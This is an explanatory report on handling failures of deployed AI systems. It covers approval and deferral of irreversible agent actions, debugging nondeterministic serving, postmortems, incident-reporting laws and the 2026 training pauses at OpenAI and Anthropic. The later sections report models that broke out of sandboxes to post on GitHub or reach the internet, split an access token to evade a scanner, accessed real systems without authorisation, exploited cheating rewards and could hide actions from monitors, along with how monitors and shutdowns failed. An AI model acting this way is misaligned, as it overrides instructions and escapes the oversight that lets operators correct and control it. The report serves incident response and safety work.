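For actions that nobody can undo, the operator can make the agent wait for a person's approval or let it act at once and accept some losses. Approval is worth its cost when

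p × s × L > c + d

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, s is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss that the operator could not recover, c is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of mistakes and each review takes two minutes of staff time, worth $1. If 1% of $40 refunds are wrong and the customers keep the money, reviewing a refund saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $40, or 32 cents. That is less than the review costs, even before counting the delay. But if an agent asks to erase records that would cost $200,000 to rebuild, and one such request in 1,000 is wrong, a review saves $160 on average.

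The formula treats mistakes as separate events, but an agent with a faulty instruction can make the same wrong refund thousands of times before anyone notices. An operator that chooses speed should therefore also set a limit, such as $2,000 of refunds an hour without approval. Where approval is required, a reviewer who sees only one bad request in 1,000 may start approving requests by habit, which would lower s.

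Automatic blocking avoids the staff costs but can stop useful work. Kang and colleagues tested a rule that blocks any change that lacks a good enough way to undo it, using six models on simulated customer service in three industries. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. For Qwen3-8B on airline tasks it rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but for the larger gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks it fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Stronger models often did worse with the rule, perhaps because they would have handled many of the blocked actions correctly. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they are better evidence of how much useful work the rule stops than of how much harm it prevents.

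*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six options between allowing an action and refusing it: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back an effect. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole design with a live agent.

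Deferring an action often takes the least effort, because it can make an irreversible action reversible for a while without involving a person. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, send supplier payments once a day, and hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. If monitoring finds a fault during that time, the operator can easily cancel the action. Some actions cannot wait, though. A customer locked out of an account needs the reset code now, and when a customer has a legal right to have data erased, the law may not allow the retailer to keep a hidden copy for long.

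## Finding the cause when a failure will not reproduce

An operator that has stopped a failure and repaired its effects still needs to know what caused it, or the failure may return with the next update. Replaying the failed request is often not enough. An AI assistant that gave a customer the wrong refund period on Tuesday may answer the same question correctly twenty times on Wednesday. The engineer then has to compare how often the failure occurs under different conditions.

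### The order of work

An investigation of this kind has six steps.

1. Contain the failure. The operator rolls back, limits or switches off the affected feature, so that customers do not pay for a slow investigation.
2. Preserve the evidence. Engineers save the full input that reached the model, the response, the trace of any tool calls, the version of every component, the sampling settings and the name of the server. They also keep one affected server running without customers, because a complete rollback would erase the faulty setup.
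3. Estimate a failure rate. Engineers replay many recorded requests of the same kind and count the bad responses.
4. Split the rate by segment and date. A rise that starts on one day suggests a change made shortly before, and a rise on one group of servers suggests a fault in their hardware or settings.
5. Swap one component at a time for its earlier version, and replay the same requests.
6. Remove the suspected cause, check that the failure stops, then restore the cause and check that the failure returns.

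A few replays can easily miss an intermittent failure. If the assistant gives the wrong refund period 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 20 replays will all be correct. An engineer needs 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Suppose the errors began after a week in which the retailer changed its system prompt, retrieval index and serving code. Engineers replay 2,000 recorded questions about refunds in five configurations:

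| Configuration | Wrong refund periods |
|---|---|
| All three components as they were during the incident | 40 |
| Old prompt, the rest unchanged | 43 |
| Old index, the rest unchanged | 38 |
| Old serving code, the rest unchanged | 2 |
| New serving code restored | 41 |

A count near 40 varies by about six through chance alone, so the old prompt and the old index made no visible difference. The old serving code almost ended the errors, and they returned with the new code, so a coincidence such as lighter evening traffic is unlikely to explain the drop. Engineers should use recorded requests when reintroducing the new code, because restoring the fault on live traffic would harm customers again. The same method works on parts of a component, as when xAI's engineers tested lines of Grok's instructions.

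Saved inputs may contain personal data. The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can record a hash (a short code calculated from the text) of each prompt and message. Identical texts produce identical hashes, so engineers can check whether two runs received the same input without reading it. But they cannot replay a request from its hash, so the operator still needs some full records, perhaps from users who have agreed to share them.

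### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation between replays comes from random sampling, which engineers can remove by setting the temperature to 0 so that the code always picks the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why identical requests can still get different answers.

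A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up long sums. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

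Thinking Machines Lab found that identical requests to a model can produce different outputs mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies. Users cannot see or control that number. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of a chip for finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

The tiny rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens scores higher, and every later token then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on the physicist's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". With batch-invariant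 kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

That cost has limited their use. *LLM-42*, a January 2026 paper on a different route to repeatable output, reports that throughput drops 56% when one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer and the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly confine deterministic serving to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable shape, which lets the server keep many of its faster kernels.

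The slowdown from making outputs reproducible has since shrunk further. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixed the choices that serving software otherwise makes according to the batch, such as which kernel to use. On standard settings, changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. The deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as those programs' standard settings, whereas Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent guarantees reproducible outputs only while the model, hardware, software version and chosen settings stay the same.

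Caching, like batching, can cause these differences. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests that sent each request alone, so no other request could affect it. Answers could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored computation for the start of a prompt or recomputed it. A useful record of a failure therefore includes the state of this cache. If the service samples at a temperature above 0, engineers also need the seed, the number that determines the random draws.

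Deterministic serving helps an engineer test whether a new prompt changed a particular answer. It can also hide the fault, because it changes the arithmetic. A bug that appears only at certain batch sizes, for example, may never occur in a deterministic replay. Engineers should therefore measure the failure rate under ordinary conditions before switching to deterministic serving. An operator that rents its model usually cannot make that switch and can only compare failure rates.

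### The Claude serving bugs of August and September 2025

The three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems show how hard these steps can be in practice.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | A fix, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks, from 4 September |

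At first, the routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic does not say how many of the misrouted requests got bad responses. If misrouting caused bad responses to an extra 10% of them, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 percentage points at first and by 1.6 points at the peak.

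The router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which seemed ordinary. Counting bad responses separately for each type of server might have revealed the connection sooner.

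Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that the controls protected users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. It has promised tools for debugging from users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

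The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that Claude's code on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to correct the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

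The workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic says the bug's behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a small test program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors.

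Engineers rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status page for the incident, described the bug as resolved. Three days later the page added that the bug had also affected Opus 3, and engineers rolled the change back for that model too. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

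The rollback was sensible because the same code had already failed on another model and reversing it did little harm. But Anthropic could not tell from the rollback whether the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4, because the other two faults had affected that model in the same weeks. Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. That removed the suspected cause from every model, including any in which nobody had noticed the bug.

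### OpenAI's goblins

The Claude weights had not changed, so the search was limited to the software around them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a fault that came from training, a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

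The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the first strong clue came from splitting the responses by segment. ChatGPT then offered several personalities, including Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit had come from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

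OpenAI then examined the reward signals used in reinforcement learning by comparing training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the habit in Nerdy responses, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, so the model had apparently carried the style over to other responses. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Training on a model's own outputs can strengthen such a habit, because each model learns from text in which its predecessor already overused the words.

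OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

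The evidence that the reward signal caused the habit is good but indirect. Retiring the personality also removed a prompt that encouraged playfulness, so the fall in mentions does not isolate the reward's effect. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Few companies would pay for such an expensive test to explain a harmless word. If the habit were dangerous, the delay in finding its cause would matter much more. A company that trains on its models' outputs should probably stop reusing suspect outputs as soon as an investigation begins.

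### Automatic attribution in agent traces

For agents, the search for a cause often starts with a trace, the record of each step in a run. Reading traces takes time. For the Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs. In each run, they looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models at the time correctly named the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

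Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current commercial models on the benchmark's short runs, which average nine steps, and its long runs, which average 29.

| Model | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
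| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long runs would be a single run. *CatchBench* (2026) likewise cannot reliably rank the top eight models on its 126 Who&When runs.

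An approximate answer may still save an engineer some reading. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that checks steps one after another found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the 184 runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is less useful than it sounds, because three steps either way can cover seven steps of a nine-step run.

TRAIL, another benchmark, has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 each whole trace at once. On research tasks, 14.6% of the errors it reported matched a labelled error in both place and type. On software tasks, which have longer traces, the figure was 1.4%, and 22.6% of those traces were too long for the model to read. When GPT-5.4 judged each step separately within a larger framework, its scores rose to 61.6% on research tasks and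 63.8% on software tasks. The researchers work for Deepchecks, the company that built the framework, so an independent test would be useful.

Comparing TRAIL scores between papers is risky. Madvil and colleagues measure the share of reported errors that are real, whereas *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes the same scores as the share of real errors that a method finds. A method that reports very few errors could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

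Larger benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that injected errors can be easy to find for the wrong reasons. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by injecting one error into a successful run, so the position of the error is known in advance. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs "nearly saturated". But Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that, in two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it read each step in isolation and could not check it against the rest of the run.

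In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points. On another benchmark, which includes errors agents made on their own, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 54.5% of the natural ones. Operators choosing an attribution tool should therefore test it on their own past failures.

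Diagnosing infrastructure failures is a related task. *From Chaos to Confidence* (Arora and Bhavya, 2025) reports that AI assistants resolved 13.8% of more than 50 simulated failures in Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. Those assistants are now old, and a newer model, Opus 4.7, found the Claude Code session bug once it had the relevant code.

For now, a model's judgement about which step caused a failure is best treated as a hypothesis to check with the removal test. Engineers can correct that step, run the rest of the task many times and see whether the success rate rises.

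### Training data and model internals

If the fault is in the model's weights, a trace can show where a run went wrong but not how the model learned the behaviour. Researchers use training-data attribution to try to identify the examples behind a behaviour. The most direct method is to remove a group of examples, retrain the model and compare the results. Because retraining a large model is expensive, researchers also use approximations that estimate how much each example influenced an output.

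OpenAI's search for creature words was a simpler form of the same idea. It worked because the habit involved obvious words, but the examples that teach a model to misread a refund policy may never mention refunds. An operator that fine-tunes a small model can practically use the direct method, training several copies with the suspect examples and several without them to allow for chance differences between training runs. A company that rents a model has no access to its training data and has to rely on the provider.

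Comparing the internal calculations of two versions is most promising when their weights are the same. Engineers can run the same request through the old and new serving code and look for the first calculation that differs by more than rounding error. If the new version has been trained further, nearly every internal number will differ, and most of the differences will be unrelated to the fault.

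A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, can sometimes identify the failing step in a trace. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on seven small open models. On the short Who&When runs, the probes were right 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best of three prompting methods on the same models. This is evidence that the models' internal numbers contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. A probe does not explain why an agent made the mistake, however, and it may rely on superficial clues. One tested by Xu and Gao found 77.8% of injected errors but only 30.9% of natural ones.

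### One root cause or several conditions

Who&When's labels assume that each failure has one decisive step, whereas Richard Cook argued that several small failures combine.

The removal test shows how the two views can conflict. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong amount because the index returned an old policy and the prompt told the agent not to ask for help. Correcting either fault would have prevented the error, so both pass the test, but Who&When would count only the earlier one. Suppose instead that two outdated documents each state the wrong amount. Correcting just one changes nothing, so neither looks like a cause. Swapping one component at a time misses such failures, so engineers who find no single cause should try reverting components in pairs.

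Experts also disagree in practice about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good plan. One might expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepted an attempt to write code. The paper suggests ranking steps by how many experts blame them, and argues that scores on older benchmarks are low partly because the labels count some reasonable answers as wrong.

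How much annotators disagree depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators also labelled the critical step in failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For short tasks with clear rules, a single label may be enough.

The compiler bug at Anthropic supports both sides. Engineers had to find the faulty calculation, and replacing it ended the problem. But the bug reached users only after the team removed a workaround, and only at certain batch sizes. It persisted because the evaluations were too noisy to reveal it, and fixing the calculation alone would have left them just as likely to miss the next bug. Searching for one removable condition is therefore the quicker way to stop a failure, but Cook's view is more useful for preventing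 others. His view also allows for cases like OpenAI's 2025 Codex investigation, which found several small faults and no large one.

### When nobody finds the cause

An operator can responsibly reverse a change that may have caused the failure before confirming that it did, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4, if the old version is safe and the reversal causes little disruption. Reversing several changes at once may stop the harm sooner but doesn't show which one caused it, so engineers should keep testing them separately on recorded requests.

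The operator can also block the symptom. After the corrupted output, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, which would catch a similar fault with a different cause. The retailer could use a program to compare every refund period in a reply with the current policy before the customer sees the reply.

If complaints stop, the failure may still be occurring at a lower rate. The operator should keep the evidence, continue grading responses to the affected kind of request and state how low a rate it has ruled out. By the rule of three, if 3,000 independent responses contain no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Until then, telling users that the problem has not recurred is more honest than calling it resolved.

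If a severe failure hasn't recurred for a while, that is weak evidence that it has been fixed, because a failure can be too rare to show up in that time and still be unacceptable. If a retailer's assistant once showed a customer's address to a stranger and nobody knows why, the retailer should keep the feature off until it has found the cause or removed the assistant's access to other customers' addresses.

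## Reviewing the incident, reporting it and resuming service

After stopping a failure, an operator still has to review its response, report the incident if the law requires it, and decide when to restart anything it switched off. All three tasks depend on records that staff make during the incident, and people under pressure rarely keep good records unless someone is assigned to do it.

### Roles and rehearsals

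Google's reliability engineers divide incident work into roles adapted from a system that American firefighters developed for wildfires. An incident commander decides what to do and assigns the work, and should not also look for the bug. An operations lead makes every change to the live system, so that two engineers don't apply conflicting fixes. A communications lead keeps managers, support staff and users informed, and a planner keeps the log and lists the temporary changes that must be undone later. One person can hold several roles in a small team.

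On an AI service, people also have to grade responses before and after each change and save the evidence before a rollback.

In the simplest rehearsal, one person describes a past incident step by step, and the staff on duty explain what they would check and do. An hour-long rehearsal can reveal a missing password or an outdated contact list, but it cannot show whether the controls work. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. More than 90% of the exposure came after detection, so a faster alarm would have shortened it very little. Operators should regularly trigger the real shutdown on a harmless run, time it, and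 practise stopping the run by hand in case the automatic shutdown fails.

### What a postmortem contains

A useful postmortem has five parts. The table shows them for the retailer's serving-code fault, which raised the share of refund periods stated wrongly from 0.1% to 2%. Suppose customers ask 20,000 questions about refunds a day.

| Part | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Monday 09:00, the new code goes live. Tuesday 11:00, the first complaint arrives. Wednesday 14:00, engineers declare an incident. Wednesday 16:00, the rollback finishes. |
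| Exposure | About 870 extra wrong answers in 55 hours |
| Detection delay | 53 hours, of which 27 came after the first complaint |
| Contributing conditions | The code fails at some batch sizes, the release tests had no refund questions, and support staff filed the complaints under "returns" |
| Actions | A program checks every refund period against the policy before the customer sees it. The head of the assistant team owns this, and it is due in two weeks. Test: staff plant 50 wrong replies, and the program must block them all. |

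The exposure is 20,000 × 0.019 × 55/24, or about 870. The rollback took only two of the 55 hours, so speeding it up should not be the main action. The retailer also needs a list of the customers who received wrong answers, because it may have to honour what the assistant promised them. It would be encouraging if the program blocked all 50 planted replies, but it could still miss 6% of such replies.

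Each action needs a test because finished work does not always reach users. While checking its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security risk. But the project had not released a new version, so a team that closed the action when it changed the code would have done so while other software was still using the faulty version.

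### Blameless review and accountability

In a blameless review, the reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. If an engineer removes a safeguard because the notes call it obsolete, the reviewers correct the notes and do not punish the engineer. The main reason to avoid punishment is that engineers who expect it hide mistakes, and the operator then learns less from each incident.

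Anthropic took this approach to its models' training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about these environments as false alarms. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Critics object that reviews that assign no blame let people avoid answering for the result. A review could describe a manager's decision to ignore a warning as a "process gap", and the manager could do the same again. Defenders reply that people can be held accountable without blame, because each follow-up action has a named owner who must report on it, and deliberate wrongdoing, such as faking test results, goes to a separate disciplinary process.

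The reply is convincing for slips by engineers, but weaker when someone knowingly accepted a risk, as when OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. In such cases the postmortem should record who made the decision, what evidence they had and why they set it aside. Blameless review is also an internal practice that does not bind regulators or courts.

Blaming the model can end an inquiry too early, just as blaming an engineer can. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. But it also found that the prompts had wrongly described Claude as having no internet access, and that one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks evaluators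 to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false.

### What companies publish

Published accounts of AI failures usually include a timeline, a technical cause and a list of changes. They tend to give less detail about how many answers or people were affected. Anthropic did not say how many bad answers its 2025 routing error caused, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people its sycophantic model had harmed. Companies also seldom give deadlines for the changes they promise, or report later whether the changes worked. They have some legitimate reasons for leaving things out, such as users' privacy and security holes that are still open. A less legitimate reason is that an estimate of harm is useful to anyone who sues them.

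Recent incident accounts have improved in some respects. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its findings on the Hugging Face incident. In assessing its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. It also describes one of the tests it has since added, a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets.

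### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require companies to report certain AI incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
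| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
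| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

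California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the other by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

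Most failures of a deployed AI service are well below these thresholds, including all the retailer's wrong refunds. But the leaked address falls under EU data protection law, which normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A company that uses a high-risk system built by somebody else must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, as well as the authorities.

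The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so an operator with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating an incident also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This is another reason to keep a copy of the faulty version when rolling back.

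### Deciding to resume

Before restarting a paused service, the operator needs to know what has changed since the incident, what tests show that the change works, how much exposure to allow at first, and what result would stop the service again. A lack of failures during the pause is not evidence that the service is safe to restart, because it was switched off. Suppose the retailer wants to restart the feature that leaked an address. It has removed the assistant's access to other customers' records, and staff have tried and failed to extract addresses that they planted in those records. The retailer could restart the feature for 1% of customers and stop it at the first confirmed leak.

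*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to dangerous models, treats recovery as a stage to plan in advance. It divides the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The measures it proposes, as summarised in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), range from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting the model down. An operator can also resume service gradually by replacing a shutdown with restrictions and then removing them one at a time.

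### The pauses and restarts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most capable models in 2026. Most of the paused work was training, testing and internal use, but the companies faced the same questions about restarting as the operator of a public service would.

| Work paused | Restart | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a model built for long tasks | Several weeks before 20 July | Access was limited |
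| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After two weeks, by 18 August | The largest run until 28 August, and some smaller ones for longer |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | By 31 August | Some of the training environments |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 1 October, after 11 days | Training had no internet access |
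| Anthropic's first stage of training for its next model | January 2027 at the earliest | The training had not begun |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a restart. The company had told a model to post some results only on its internal Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) and published the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces that the scanner did not recognise.

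Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look harmless alone. The monitor can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

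This is relevant evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of bad actions the monitor caught. It also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action on every replay. A replay without trouble may therefore mean only that the model didn't try anything. If the model misbehaves in ten of 40 replays and the monitor catches all ten, the monitor could still be missing up to 26% of such actions, because only those ten replays tested it.

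The severity ratings are also debatable. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine, but it timed out. It might have done little damage even if it had finished. Still, an operator should rate a miss by what the action could have done, since the next command may not time out.

OpenAI restarted its other work in stages after the Hugging Face incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company checked each research workload separately before letting it resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment work, and ran smaller training jobs to gather evidence before the largest one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

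Anthropic had used a similar method in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and required a new certificate for each repaired one. Clearing items one by one is only as reliable as the reviewers, though, and some of Anthropic's had wrongly dismissed warnings.

OpenAI also set a rule for when to stop again. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible when a breach could do great harm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

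In September, the model that gained internet access ran for two and a half hours after the alarm, five times those 30 minutes. OpenAI paused training again and used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found new ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October.

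OpenAI also reduced the exposure by training its frontier models without internet access, using a stored copy of web material instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not specified which improvements would justify restoring access. A company that doesn't specify this in advance can lower its standard later without anyone noticing.

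Outsiders can check few of these decisions. In October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

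In its latest pause, which did not follow an incident, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

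Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the work is good enough to end the delay. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection about when to restart is harder to answer, but Anthropic could address much of it by publishing its criteria before January and letting an independent evaluator confirm that it has met them.

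## Failures that fast recovery cannot repair

Rollbacks, fallbacks and shutdowns all end a failure sooner. How much that helps depends on when the harm occurs. Some harm occurs at once, and some builds up until the failure ends:

loss = immediate harm + hourly harm × hours until recovery

Suppose a failure costs $10 million immediately and another $10,000 for every hour it lasts. Recovering in one hour instead of 48 reduces the total loss from $10.48 million to $10.01 million, or only 4.5%. If the immediate cost were $100,000, the same improvement would reduce the loss from $580,000 to $110,000, or 81%.

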